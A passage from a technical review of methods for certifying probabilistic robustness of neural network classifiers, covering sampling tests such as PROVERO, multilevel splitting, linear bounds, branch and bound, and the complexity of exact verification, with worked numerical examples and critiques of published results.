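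Baluta and colleagues built such a test into a tool called PROVERO. The user sets a threshold (here ρ), a gap η and an error probability α, and the tool answers Yes or No with the guarantee

P(Yes) ≥ 1 − α if p(x) ≤ ρ

P(No) ≥ 1 − α if p(x) > ρ + η

The test gives no guarantee when the failing fraction is between ρ and ρ + η, so a Yes supports only the claim p(x) ≤ ρ + η. In one reported setting, ρ is 0.0001 and η is 0.001, so a Yes certifies only that the failing fraction is at most 0.0011, eleven times the nominal threshold.

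PROVERO works through a series of easier questions. To tell a failing fraction below a from one above b, it draws

N = ln(1/α′) · (√(3a) + √(2b))² / (b − a)²

perturbations, where α′ is the share of the error budget for that question. The formula comes from Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a sample fraction is likely to stray from the true one, and N is small when a and b lie far apart. The tool starts with one wide interval below ρ, where a clear result means Yes, and one wide interval above ρ + η, where a clear result means No. If neither settles the matter, it halves both intervals towards the threshold and tries again. When the intervals are as narrow as η, it runs one last test between ρ and ρ + η. Dividing α by the largest possible number of questions keeps the total risk of a wrong answer below α.

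At ρ = η = α = 0.01, the first question above the threshold takes about 20 draws, enough to reject an image that fails on nearly all perturbations. The last takes about 9,600, and all of them together take roughly 20,700.

Baluta and colleagues compare PROVERO with a plain estimation method that takes 12 ln(1/α)/η² draws whatever the threshold, or 55 million for η = 0.001 and α = 0.01. They report that PROVERO needed 27 times fewer draws at ρ = η = 0.01, about 74 times fewer on large networks at ρ = η = 0.001, and 687 times fewer at ρ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, where it averaged 80,424 draws per image.

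Little of this saving comes from stopping early. In all three settings η is at least as large as ρ, so the interval below ρ is too narrow for the tool to use, and it has to go through every question for an image that deserves a Yes. The median of 83,121 draws in the last setting matches the total for a complete run. Most of the saving comes from formulas that account for how small ρ is, and an exact binomial test does that better. For ρ = η = α = 0.01, about 3,100 draws with at most 44 failures give the same guarantee as PROVERO's 20,700. For the setting with the average of 80,424, about 10,600 draws with at most four failures are enough. The tester can also stop as soon as the failures exceed the limit, because the outcome is then certain and the error probabilities don't change.

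A much older sequential test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, needs even fewer draws on good images. After each draw, it compares two hypotheses, here failing fractions of 0.01 and 0.02, and stops when the results so far are 100 times as likely under one as under the other. The risk of each kind of error is at most 1%, and an image with no failures passes after about 450 draws.

PROVERO's more lasting result is that sampling can give an answer when formal verification cannot. Baluta and colleagues tested 33 MNIST networks and five large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, using up to 100 correctly classified images per network and several radii. PROVERO returned a Yes or a No in over 95% of the MNIST cases and over 98% of the ImageNet cases. ERAN, a formal verifier, was inconclusive for more than half of the MNIST inputs at radii above 0.05 and ran out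 of time on every ImageNet network. Whenever ERAN proved that an image had no failing perturbation, PROVERO correctly answered Yes.

The same tool can search for the largest radius at which the failing fraction stays below about one in a thousand. Baluta and colleagues call this radius "adversarial hardness" and compare it, over 25 images per network, with the smallest perturbation that an attack finds. The average correlation was 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for the C&W attack, another gradient-based search, so images that resist random noise at larger radii tend to resist attacks at larger radii too. Baluta and colleagues suggest using the measure to compare the robustness of two networks. The correlations are weaker evidence for this use, because they compare images within one network, and the ranking of networks can reverse between random noise and attacks, as it did for Robey and colleagues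 on CIFAR-10.

### From one input to a test set

With 95% confidence per image, an image that misses the tolerance still has up to a 5% chance of passing. If the claim concerns particular images, such as a manufacturer's list of approved road signs, every pass has to be right. Dividing α by the number of images keeps the overall risk of any false pass within the original α. For 10,000 images and an overall risk of 5%, the per-image α is 0.000005, and the zero-failure rule at ρ = 0.01 requires 1,215 draws per image instead of 299. The number of draws rises only about fourfold because n grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

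A claim about the share of passing inputs is less demanding. Let a be the true ProbAcc for the population from which the test images come, and s the probability that a random image passes the sampling test. Images that meet the tolerance pass with probability at most 1 and the others with probability at most α, so

s ≤ a + α(1 − a), and therefore a ≥ (s − α) / (1 − α)

Suppose that 8,800 of 10,000 test images get through 299 draws without a failure. Because the images are themselves a random sample, the binomial bound can be applied to them too, and it puts s at 87.5% or more with 95% confidence. The formula then gives a ProbAcc(0.01) of at least 86.8%. Reporting 88% would ignore both the images that passed by luck and the chance involved in choosing the images. The guarantee covers only inputs that arise in the same way as the test images, and which inputs to count in the denominator must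 be decided separately.

By the earlier bound, a classifier with ProbAcc a at tolerance ρ has an average failing fraction of at most aρ + (1 − a). If 80% of inputs pass at ρ = 0.01, the average is at most 0.208. It is also more than 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, because the other 20% of inputs each have a failing fraction above 0.01. The upper bound is about 100 times the lower bound.

The average failing fraction is best measured directly, which is easy. If one image and one perturbation of it are drawn at random, the probability of failure equals this average. One draw for each of 10,000 random images therefore gives a Clopper-Pearson bound that accounts for the randomness in both the images and the perturbations. Using the same 10,000 draws on only 100 images gives a less precise estimate. For a population made up equally of the toy images A to D, the standard error would rise from 0.4 to 2.6 percentage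 points, because the result depends mostly on the few images like D. Robey and colleagues' appendix mentions ten draws per image for average accuracy on MNIST, which is plenty, but ten would be far too few for ProbAcc(0.01).

### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim argue that the average is better to certify than ProbAcc, because any ProbAcc from a statistical test depends on a tolerance and a significance level, and a developer can raise the score by loosening either. They define tower robustness as the probability that the classifier is right at a random point in the ball around a random input. The name refers to the tower law, by which the overall average equals the average of the averages within each ball. With uniform noise, tower robustness is the same as average probabilistic robustness.

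Their contribution is a pair of bounds. The tester runs the exact binomial test on every test image and records the share s that passes. Tower robustness then lies between

lower: (1 − ρ)(s − α) / (1 + α)

upper: 1 − ρ + ρs / (1 − α)

Each image that meets the tolerance adds 1 − ρ to the lower bound, and the others add nothing. The upper bound subtracts ρ for each image that does not meet the tolerance. The terms in α account for errors in the test. For s = 0.8, ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the bounds are 70.7% and 99.8%.

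A sign error in the proof makes the lower bound looser than necessary by putting 1 + α in the denominator instead of 1 − α. Correcting it raises the bound from 70.7% to 78.2%. The upper bound has a worse problem. It assumes that the test passes at least a fraction 1 − α of the images that meet the tolerance, but no fixed number of draws ensures this for images just inside the tolerance. Both formulas also treat the test-set value of s as exact, which ignores an uncertainty of about half a percentage point for 10,000 images.

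Mu and Lim computed the bounds for networks from six training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the 10,000 test images of each. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, a network trained with the CVaR method of Robey and colleagues had the highest lower bound, above 90.6%, followed by a PGD-trained network at slightly over 80%. Bounds this high require small values of ρ and α. With both at the default of 0.1, even a flawless classifier would get a lower bound of only 73.6%. Mu and Lim consider this dependence an advantage, because a developer who wants a higher bound has to use smaller values, and the bound is valid at any setting.

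Direct sampling is still the better way to certify the average. Robey and colleagues measured 93.77% for their CVaR-trained network at the same radius, and a binomial interval around this figure is about one percentage point wide. Mu and Lim's bounds are useful when a supplier has published only a ProbAcc and its significance level. They also let a tester combine sampling with formal proof. Images proved to have no failing perturbations count fully towards the average, and the tester estimates the rest by sampling.

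### Probably approximately global robustness

The tolerance can also apply to inputs instead of perturbations. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, allow a small share of inputs to be fragile and leave the definition of "fragile" to a separate local check. For each input x the check returns a distance r(x) to the nearest point that the network labels differently. The network also gives a confidence c(x), the probability that it assigns to its chosen label. With c₀ for a minimum confidence, the claim has the form

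P_{x∼D}[ r(x) < ε given c(x) ≥ c₀ ] < τ

so that among inputs which the network labels with confidence c₀ or more, fewer than a fraction τ have a differently labelled point within the radius ε. (Blohm and colleagues write ρ for the radius and ε for the probability.) The condition on confidence is there because some inputs always lie next to a decision boundary, and only a classifier that gives every input the same label could be robust at all of them. The reference is the network's own label, not the correct one.

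To certify the claim, the tester draws inputs, runs the local check on each and plots them by distance and confidence. Violations for a given ε and c₀ all fall in one corner of the plot, where the distance is below ε and the confidence is at least c₀. If a large random sample has no point in that corner, the corner probably contains few inputs. For one corner fixed in advance, this is the zero-failure rule again. Blohm and colleagues want a statement that holds for every corner at once, so that the user can choose ε and c₀ after seeing the data. They use a result on "ε-nets", samples that hit every region of a given family whose probability is at least some τ₀. The sample size s has to satisfy

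s ≥ (2 / (τ₀ ln 2)) · ( ln(1/α) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sτ₀/8)) )

The factor 2 before ln(2s) is the VC dimension of the family of corners, a measure of how many ways the regions can split a set of points. The formula does not depend on the input size, the number of classes or the network.

For τ₀ = 0.0001 and 99% overall confidence, Blohm and colleagues sample 989,534 inputs in their experiments. The zero-failure rule for a single corner would need about 53,000, so being able to choose the corner after sampling takes about 19 times as many inputs. A second step estimates the share of inputs with confidence at least c₀. If that share is at least 1%, the bound on the fraction of these inputs that are fragile is 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1%. The tester can also draw a curve from the sample that gives, for each confidence level, the smallest distance found at that level or above. A new input then gets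 a radius from its confidence, without a separate robustness check.

The certificate's reliability depends on the local check. Blohm and colleagues used PGD for the runs with 989,534 inputs. PGD can miss a closer failing point, so those certificates are only as reliable as its search. They also used auto_LiRPA, a tool that proves no point within a given radius gets a different label. Its proofs are slower, and those runs used 31,635 inputs and a bound of 5% instead of 1%. A run took about four hours on a network with 1.7 million parameters.

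Both checks are worst-case, so an input with one failing perturbation in 70 million counts as fragile. The certificate therefore does not limit any input's failing fraction; "probably" refers to the sample and "approximately" to the share of inputs. The theorem accepts any check that assigns a distance to an input, so a tester could instead use the largest radius at which sampling supports p(x) ≤ ρ. With 299 draws for each of 989,534 inputs, each radius tried would take nearly 300 million runs of the network, and the certificate would count inputs that passed the sampling test by chance.

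Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked each certificate against 10,000 unseen test images. The images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs. Most of the 19 violations came from a few splits of the data. Excluding those splits leaves 5 violations in 180 runs, or 2.8%, which is still above the 1% that the confidence level allows.

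The inputs themselves are a weaker point. Neither data set has a million spare images, so Blohm and colleagues made their samples by adding Gaussian noise to validation images. The strict guarantee then covers the noisy copies. They prove a version for the real distribution that replaces the bound τ₀/p_min with

(τ₀ + Λ) / (p_min − Λ)

where p_min is the minimum share of confident inputs (1% above) and Λ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. At Λ = 0.002 the 1% bound becomes 26%, and at Λ = 0.005 it exceeds 100%. A tester with 10,000 genuine inputs may do better without the noise. The formula then gives τ₀ = 0.0072 at the same confidence, which limits fragile inputs to about 2.9% of the most confident quarter.

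## Bounding very small failing fractions

Plain random sampling becomes slow when failures are rare. If the failing fraction is p and a tester draws n perturbations, the relative standard error of the estimate is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

An error of 10% therefore takes about 100/p draws, or 100 million when p is one in a million. At Baluta and colleagues' 0.003 seconds per draw, that is three and a half days of computing for one photograph. The zero-failure rule needs fewer draws, but still takes three trillion for a tolerance of one in a trillion. Rare-event simulation reduces the number of draws by steering random inputs towards failure. Formal methods derive a bound from the network's weights without sampling.

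### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, which dates from a 1951 study of particle transmission. It replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. The chain needs a score that measures how close a perturbed input is to failing, and Webb and colleagues use their property function s, the margin between raw outputs (logits) that reaches zero where the label changes. For any rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < 0,

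p = P[s ≥ L₁] · P[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] · … · P[s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1}]

The algorithm draws N perturbations from Q, called particles, and sorts them by score. It sets L₁ to the score that a tenth of them reach or exceed, so the first factor is 0.1. It then replaces the other nine tenths with random copies of the particles that reached L₁.

Since many particles are now identical copies, the algorithm moves each one many times. Each move proposes a small random step, which the algorithm accepts only if the new point is in the ball and scores at least L₁. (If Q is not uniform, acceptance also depends on how likely the new point is under Q.) These moves form a Markov chain, and if it runs long enough, the particles are distributed like fresh draws from the region above L₁. The algorithm then sets L₂ in the same way and repeats until the threshold reaches zero. The last factor is the share of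 particles that fail, and the product of all the factors is the estimate of p.

For p = one in a million, six factors of 0.1 are needed. With 10,000 particles and ideal mixing, meaning that the moves make every particle an independent draw, the relative error is about

√(6 · 0.9 / (10,000 · 0.1)) = 0.073

or 7%. Plain sampling would take 185 million draws to match it. The moves aren't free, however. At 1,000 moves per particle, the five refills between the six factors take 50 million runs of the network, so the saving is less than fourfold. It grows quickly for rarer failures. At p = one in a trillion the algorithm needs about 110 million runs for an error of 10%, which is nearly a million times fewer than plain sampling.

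### Agreement with plain sampling

Webb and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network, of which 172 have a violation. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the eight rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. The two methods' estimates agreed where violations were common enough for both to detect.

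Webb and colleagues next tested image classifiers, with uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball over a range of radii. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used ten test images from each dataset and networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. Splitting took a few minutes per estimate, while plain sampling with five billion draws took about twenty. On MNIST, splitting needed at least 250 moves per particle for acceptably accurate estimates and 1,000 for highly accurate ones. It needed more on CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input values. The largest network was a DenseNet with about two million parameters for CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). Memory limited splitting to 300 particles on this network, and a run took five to fifteen minutes, compared with an hour for plain sampling.

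The results agreed again, but the check on the DenseNet is weak. Its plain estimates used five million draws, which give 10% accuracy only for failing fractions above about one in 50,000. No independent estimate confirms the much smaller fractions that splitting is needed for.

In a final experiment, they followed an MNIST network through certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, at a radius that rose to 0.1 of the pixel range. They measured the failing fraction around 50 test images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.1, failures were already very rare for most images before this training began. Training reduced the failing fraction at 0.2, but at 0.3 robustness began to fall after about 20 passes through the data. A yes-or-no certificate at radius 0.1 would not have revealed these changes at the larger radii, and computing certificates at those radii exhausted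 the GPU's memory.

### The last-particle test

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test with a stated error rate. At each step, their algorithm removes only the lowest-scoring particle and replaces it with a copy of another, moved t times while keeping its score above the removed particle's. The tester sets a critical probability, here the tolerance ρ, and a significance level α. The input fails as soon as every particle is misclassified, and passes if this has not happened after m steps.

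The choice of m relies on a theorem about ideal refreshing. Let Λ be minus the logarithm of the probability of scoring above the current threshold. With N particles, each removal raises Λ by a random amount that averages 1/N and follows an exponential distribution. After m removals the total follows a gamma distribution, whatever the network. The tester can therefore compute the m for which

P(pass) ≤ α whenever p(x) > ρ

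The number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, whereas the number of plain draws grows with 1/ρ itself.

Tit and colleagues mostly use two particles, which requires very little computation but makes the test reject many good inputs. The table applies their formula to a tolerance of one in a million at 99% confidence, with 40 moves per step and assuming ideal refreshing. The last row is the zero-failure rule for plain sampling.

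| Particles | Steps m | Runs of the network | Chance of passing if p = 10⁻⁷ | Chance of passing if p = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 1,680 | 6% | 22% |
| 20 | 317 | 12,680 | 62% | over 99% |
| 200 | 2,887 | 115,480 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Plain sampling | – | 4.6 million | 63% | 95% |

Tit and colleagues defend small N because they also count passing an input with any failures, however rare, as an error. For someone who has deliberately set a tolerance, 20 particles are a better choice. Two particles also give a poor estimate of p. The logarithm of the estimate has a standard deviation of √(ln(1/p)/N), which for N = 2 and p = one in a million amounts to a factor of about 14 in either direction.

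On 100 ImageNet photographs per network, with ρ = 10⁻¹⁵ and 20 moves per step, the test took an average of 1,000 to 1,500 network runs and 15 to 34 seconds per photograph. For ResNet50, a standard image network, it passed 81% of the photographs at a radius of 0.02 and 59% at 0.06. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, it passed 85% of images, while the formal verifier DeepPoly proved only 22% free of failures. The gap arises partly because some images have failures too rare to make the test reject them, and partly because DeepPoly's bounds are too loose to settle others.

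### Using the gradient

Random moves are inefficient in an image with thousands of pixel values, because few random directions raise the score. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use the network's gradient to choose better ones. Their method replaces the hard thresholds with a gradual preference. It gives each particle the weight

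e^(−βV), where V = max(−s, 0)

so V is zero for a failing input and grows with the distance of the score from failure. At β = 0 all particles count equally, and as β rises the population concentrates on failing inputs. Each increase of β gives one factor of the product, namely the average of e^(−(increase)·V) over the current particles.

Between increases, each particle follows the gradient of the score, with random momentum added, for one step (Langevin Monte Carlo) or several (Hamiltonian Monte Carlo). An accept-or-reject rule then corrects the distribution. Both methods require a model with gradients, so they cannot be used on decision forests.

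The reduction in computation is large on the hardest cases. For one image, with an MNIST network and uniform noise of radius 0.15, the reference failing fraction was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The original splitting algorithm needed at least 500 moves per level to approach this value, while the Hamiltonian version needed about ten and varied less from run to run. On ImageNet, the gradient methods produced stable estimates for MobileNetV2 (about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at radius 0.13) and ResNet18 (about 10⁻⁸ at radius 0.01), using one photograph for each network. The ImageNet comparisons allowed roughly ten thousand to several hundred thousand calls, counting each gradient as two.

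The reference values come from long runs of the Hamiltonian method itself, so comparing against them cannot reveal an error that all runs share. Tit and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average and converges as the number of particles grows, but they give no confidence level for a finite run, and so lose the error rate of the 2021 test.

### How these estimates fail

Splitting most often fails by underestimating the failing fraction. If the moves are too few or too small, the copies stay close to their parents and the population never reaches the parts of the region that contain failures. On the ResNet18 photograph, where the reference value is 10⁻⁸, the original splitting algorithm returned zero even with many particles and many moves. Plain sampling would probably have found a failure within 300 million draws.

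The 2021 test moves its particles with a random walk. In the 2023 experiments, the same kind of walk gave estimates of the failing fraction well below the reference on MNIST and MobileNetV2, and a test that underestimates this fraction can pass inputs it should reject. The 2021 test's guarantee holds exactly only if every refreshed particle is an independent draw, which the proof ensures only in the limit of infinitely many moves.

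Tit and colleagues measured the error directly on the aircraft-collision networks by comparing the 2021 test, run with ρ = 10⁻⁵⁰, with a complete formal verifier on 225 cases. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier proved safe, but also nine that the verifier rejected. Unless the failing regions are extremely thin slivers, the more plausible explanation for these nine errors is that two particles with 40 moves each did not reach those regions. Tit and colleagues instead attribute the errors to a critical probability that was still not low enough. This seems unlikely because the networks have five inputs, so a failing box of probability 10⁻⁵⁰ would have sides one ten-billionth of the input range, finer than single-precision arithmetic can resolve. Ten repeated runs did not expose the errors because they all gave the same decisions.

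Small isolated regions are a separate difficulty, and more moves may not help. Suppose that the score rises steadily towards failure only inside a pocket that holds one in 100,000 of the perturbations, and that a tenth of the pocket fails, so p is one in a million. Elsewhere the score rises to just below zero and stops. With 10,000 starting particles, the chance that none lands in the pocket is 90%. Those runs move towards regions that contain no failures and return zero, while the others return about ten times the true value. The estimate is right on average, but most individual runs are useless, and five runs in a row would all return zero 60% of the time.

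Every method that only queries the network has this limitation on some networks. If scores outside the failing region gave no indication of where that region was, 1,680 queries would have less than a 0.2% chance of hitting a region of probability one in a million. The low query counts in the table depend on the score guiding the search towards failing inputs.

A zero estimate does not by itself prove that there are no failures. Splitting would run forever if no failure existed, so Webb and colleagues stop it and report zero once the running product falls below a cutoff. The cutoff in the certified-training experiment was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, but a tiny cutoff does not make the search more thorough. They acknowledge that failures may lie in a set whose probability is below the cutoff, possibly zero.

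A positive estimate is stronger evidence because it comes with failing inputs. For the gradient method with a fixed schedule of β, the estimate is correct on average even when mixing is poor. By Markov's inequality it exceeds twenty times the true value at most 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at least a twentieth of the estimate. There is no matching upper bound, so these methods are better at rejecting a classifier than at approving one. Before relying on a low estimate, the tester should keep doubling the numbers of moves and particles until the estimate stops rising, check the method against plain sampling at a larger radius where failures are common, and run a PGD attack. If the attack finds a failing point, the tester can start a few particles there and see whether the failing region around it is larger than the estimate implies.

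### Probability bounds from linear functions

Formal methods can give an upper bound on p that doesn't depend on luck. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from existing verification tools such as CROWN. These tools work through the network layer by layer and compute a linear function that never exceeds the margin, here the output for the predicted label minus the output for one rival label:

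A·x + d ≤ margin(x) for every x in the ball

Let μ be the value of the linear function at the clean input. The worst perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball lowers this value by ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, so a worst-case proof needs μ > ε‖A‖₁. Random noise rarely pushes every pixel in the worst direction at once. If the noise on each pixel is independent, symmetric around zero and at most ε in size, Hoeffding's inequality gives

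P[margin ≤ 0] ≤ exp( −μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²) )

where ‖A‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. The bound is at most ρ if μ ≥ ε‖A‖₂·√(2 ln(1/ρ)).

For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and coefficients that all have size 1, the worst-case proof requires a margin μ > 784ε. Tolerating failure on one in 10,000 nearby inputs requires only μ ≥ 120ε, and tolerating one in a trillion requires μ ≥ 208ε. The second tolerance is a hundred million times stricter but requires less than twice the margin and no extra computation. With ten classes, the bound on the failing fraction is the sum of the bounds for the nine rival labels.

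Weng and colleagues report the largest radius they could certify for fully connected networks, averaged over ten random test images. They describe the results as holding with "99.99% confidence". This is a probability over the noise, so it corresponds to ρ = 0.0001. It is not a statistical confidence level, because the method draws no samples.

| Network (hidden layers × units) | Worst-case radius | Radius for p ≤ 0.0001 | Radius for p ≤ 0.95 | Gain at 0.0001 |
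|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 0.0531 | 79% |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 | 76% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 11% |

The example with equal coefficients suggests that the radius could grow more than sixfold at ρ = 0.0001, but the measured gains are far smaller. The linear function has to hold over the whole ball, so it becomes looser as the ball grows. In the deeper networks, this looseness outweighs the gain from allowing failures almost immediately. For the CIFAR-10 network with five layers, allowing 95% of perturbations to fail instead of one in 10,000 enlarges the radius by less than 1%. Beyond that radius the bound gives no useful guarantee, although the network may still be reliable. If the pixel range is 1,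 a radius of 0.0026 is less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255, and about a twelfth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

PROVEN also has a version for Gaussian noise, but this noise can leave the ball, where the linear function no longer applies. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation to a third of the radius, so that each pixel stays inside 99.7% of the time. With 784 independent pixels, however, all of them stay inside only 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or 12%, of the time. The Gaussian figures are therefore approximations, as the formula indicates, and a tester who needs a proof should use the version for bounded noise.

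### Splitting the input region

When one bound for the whole ball is too loose, a verifier can divide the ball into boxes and bound the network on each. This is branch and bound, which many exact verifiers use to search for a single failing point. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses it to bound p. If the network's bounds prove that every point in a box fails, the algorithm adds the box's probability to a lower bound on p. If they prove that no point fails, it subtracts the box's probability from an upper bound on p, which starts at 1. It splits each undecided box in two and bounds the network on each half, taking the most probable boxes first.

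A toy network with two inputs shows the process. Let u and v be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the network err when

max(u − 0.5, 0) + max(v − 0.5, 0) > 0.5

The errors fill the triangle in the top right corner of the square, between the points (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), so p = 0.125. The verifier doesn't know this and computes only the smallest and largest value that the left side can take in a box. Over the whole square that is 0 to 1, which decides nothing. In each round it cuts every undecided square into four. (Boxes that merely touch the boundary count as decided here, because the points on it have probability zero.)

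| Round | Boxes checked | Probability proven to fail | Probability undecided | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 to 0.1875 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0938 | 0.0625 | 0.0938 to 0.1563 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.1094 | 0.0313 | 0.1094 to 0.1406 |

After round 4, the verifier has proved that the network meets a tolerance of 0.15 but not a tolerance of 0.1. Both results are certain, so they need no confidence level. With a tolerance of exactly 0.125, the verifier would run forever, because the bounds approach p from both sides without ever settling the comparison. Boetius and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finishes if the bounding and splitting rules are suitable, p differs from the tolerance, and ties between labels have probability zero. They do not account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, so a strict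 safety case would need a further step.

In the example, each round halves the gap between the bounds and doubles the number of undecided boxes. If a flat boundary cuts diagonally through d inputs, each halving takes roughly 2^(d−1) times as many boxes. That is 16 times as many for five inputs, and too many to process for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Boetius and colleagues speed up the method by using tight linear bounds, choosing which input to split, and processing many boxes at once on a graphics processor.

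The algorithm's main robustness result is on the aircraft-collision networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden units. It took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier exact tool. It can also handle statements that combine several probabilities, such as a limit on the ratio between approval rates for two groups of loan applicants. The algorithm needs a distribution for which the probability of every box can be computed. This includes independent noise on each input, mixtures and, after a linear transformation, correlated Gaussian noise.

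For a controller with a handful of measured inputs, branch and bound is the best choice because it gives a proof in seconds. It can still help with an image classifier if the requirement concerns only a few parameters, such as brightness and contrast. The tester can put a small function that applies these changes in front of the network and split the parameter space instead of the pixel space.

### Why exact answers are out of reach in general

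Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a failing fraction is within the tolerance is PP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class PP (probabilistic polynomial time). PP contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast randomised algorithm answers correctly more than half the time. The margin above half can be so small that nobody could repeat the algorithm often enough to learn the answer.

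The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether at least half of all true-or-false assignments to n variables satisfy a given logical formula. Huang and colleagues build a small network of ReLU units, which output max(z, 0), to compute the formula's negations and clauses. The network gives one label when the formula holds and another when it doesn't, so at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula exactly when the network meets a tolerance of one half.

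With 30 variables there are about a billion assignments. Distinguishing a formula that exactly half of them satisfy from one that falls a single assignment short of half would take on the order of 10¹⁸ random samples, because the two fractions differ by only about one in a billion. Checking every assignment would be faster, but with 784 variables neither approach is feasible.

Allowing a small fraction of failures therefore doesn't make the exact question easier. Deciding whether any failing perturbation exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every problem in NP is also in PP. A single failing input proves that one exists, and one run of the network is enough to check it. No comparably short proof is known for the claim that at most one perturbation in a million fails. Huang and colleagues call their decision problem computationally easier than the alternative, but they are comparing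 it with computing the failing fraction exactly, which is even harder.

These results concern the worst case over all networks and all values of p. Boetius and colleagues point out that such hardness does not determine which problems are solvable in practice, as their 21-second proofs illustrate. The difficulty comes from requiring an exact threshold at ρ. If either answer is acceptable when the failing fraction is between ρ and 2ρ, as in PROVERO's test, plain sampling needs a number of draws proportional to 1/ρ, however large the network is. For ρ = 0.001 that is tens of thousands of draws, so the more complicated methods in this section are worth using only for much smaller tolerances or for networks with few inputs.

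## What happens as the tolerance shrinks to zero

Rare-event methods let a tester check tolerances of one in a million or even one in a trillion. A controller with five inputs that meets such a tolerance is generally close to adversarially robust, but an image classifier that meets it may not be. In a ball with thousands of dimensions, almost no random perturbation moves far in any one chosen direction, including the direction that leads to a failure.

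### A tolerance of exactly zero

At ρ = 0 the requirement becomes p(x) = 0, and the ρ-essential supremum becomes the ordinary essential supremum. Unlike the true maximum, the essential supremum is unaffected by perturbations of total probability zero. Suppose a classifier errs only when the first pixel changes by exactly 0.01. Uniform noise produces that value with probability zero, so p(x) = 0, but an attacker can choose it.

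For a given classifier, the two notions agree if Q gives positive probability to every small region of the perturbation set, as uniform noise does, and every failing point has other failing points all around it. Neural networks usually satisfy the second condition because their scores change continuously with the input, so a wrong label that scores strictly higher than the correct one at some point also does so nearby. The exceptions are exact ties that the software breaks in favour of the wrong label. The first condition is easier to violate. For example, if Q only changes the brightness of a photograph, p(x) = 0 does not rule out failures under other kinds of change. Requiring the tolerance to hold for every distribution on the ball also gives worst-case robustness, because if a failing point exists, one of those distributions always draws it.

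For stored images, probabilistic robustness at a small enough tolerance is exactly adversarial robustness, because the ball around an input contains finitely many images. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 levels (fewer near black or white), so the ball contains at most 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. If Q draws them with equal probability, a tolerance below 10⁻³⁷⁸⁰ allows no errors, and no sampling test could confirm that a classifier meets that requirement.

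### A tolerance of one half

At ρ = 1/2, the other end of the range, an input counts as an error if more than half of its perturbations are misclassified. With two labels and no exact ties, this error equals that of a classifier that takes a majority vote over perturbed copies. With more labels, the correct label can win the vote with less than half of the copies, so the tolerant error is at least as large as the error of the vote.

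The ρ-essential supremum at ρ = 1/2 is the median of the loss over perturbations, so it recovers the average-case objective only if the mean and median of the loss coincide. Robey and colleagues wrongly claim that it does so whenever Q is symmetric, meaning that the mean and median of Q coincide, but this doesn't ensure that those of the loss do. For the 0-1 loss, the median at an input is 0 or 1, while the mean is p(x). The toy images A to D have an average error of 15.6%, but their tolerant error at ρ = 1/2 is 25%, because only D fails on more than half of its perturbations.

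For a linear classifier with two labels, the error at ρ = 1/2 equals the clean error, because symmetric noise puts an input on the wrong side of a flat boundary more than half the time only if the clean input is already there. Similarly, the cross-entropy loss rises steadily as noise moves the input towards the boundary, so its median over the noise is the loss on the clean input, while its mean is higher. This agrees with Robey and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers, in which the optimal classifier at ρ = 1/2 is the one with the lowest clean error.

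### The margin that a tolerance requires

A flat boundary also shows what smaller tolerances require. Let Q be uniform on an ℓ₂ ball of radius ε in d dimensions, and let the boundary lie at distance a from the input. The failing perturbations then fill a spherical cap, the part of the ball beyond the boundary. Slicing the ball at a distance sε from its centre gives a ball of one dimension less with radius ε√(1 − s²), whose volume is proportional to (1 − s²)^((d−1)/2). The fraction of the ball that lies further than tε from the centre in the direction of the boundary is therefore

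cap(t) = ∫ₜ¹ (1 − s²)^((d−1)/2) ds / ∫₋₁¹ (1 − s²)^((d−1)/2) ds

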